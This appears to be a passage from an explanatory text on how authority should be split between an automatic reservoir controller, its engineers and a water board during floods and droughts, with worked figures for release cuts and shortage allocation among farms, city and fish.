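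How much authority an automatic controller should have can depend on how full the reservoir is. If a flood brings in 500 cubic metres per second more than the dam releases, 40 million cubic metres of free space will last about 22 hours, which is enough time for an engineer to approve opening the spillway. In a wet year with only 2 million cubic metres free, the space will last 67 minutes, and the controller might need permission to follow a prewritten emergency order if no engineer answers.

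Every Monday a program proposes a weekly water release, and the engineer accepts or changes it. The engineer has time to review the proposal and may know about a canal repair or an early harvest that the program hasn't accounted for. The authority should still check whether the engineer's changes improve the results.

Keeping the old setting when nobody responds is unsafe in a drought, because delay makes the eventual cut larger. The original plan releases about 4.7 million cubic metres a week. If inflow is half the forecast in the first four weeks and stays that low, the season's total release must fall from 80 to 65 million cubic metres. An engineer who acts after four weeks must cut the remaining releases by 24 per cent, and waiting another four weeks raises the cut to 35 per cent. The board could therefore order a modest automatic cut if the engineer has not answered by Wednesday, and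 allow the engineer to reverse it.

**Seasonal allocation.** The program can estimate the effects of each plan, but the board has to choose how to share the shortage. Three simple principles give different answers, in millions of cubic metres:

| Principle | Farms | City | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone loses the same share | 48 | 16 | 16 |
| City first, the others lose the same share | 45 | 20 | 15 |
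| City and fish first | 40 | 20 | 20 |

The board has several weeks to decide, people disagree about the aims, and some losses, such as a dead orchard or a vanished fish population, would be permanent. It should therefore hold hearings, choose a plan and publish its reasons. At the hearings, a farmer can present evidence that the inflow forecast is too low, or argue that orchards deserve priority.

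An appeal is useful only if the board can still act on it. If the board allocates all 80 million cubic metres on the first day, it has nothing to give a farmer who wins. It could hold back 1 million for successful appeals and distribute whatever is left near the end of the season.

The **operating rules** include the reserve of 10 million cubic metres, the minimum flow, the automatic cut and the controller's limits. The board should normally revise them between droughts, because during a drought whoever is losing water has the strongest reason to demand a change. The board also needs a narrow clause for exceptional circumstances, like the tuna commission's, in case the river behaves in a way nobody tested.

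Before adopting new rules, the board could test them in simulated droughts, much as the tuna commission tested its formula, and include some droughts worse than any on record. Between revisions of the rules, the software may improve its inflow forecasts, but neither the software nor its supplier may change the minimum flow. If the controller strands fish while obeying its limits, the board has to explain why it set them that way. If the controller breaks a limit, the authority and the supplier have to explain why nothing stopped it.
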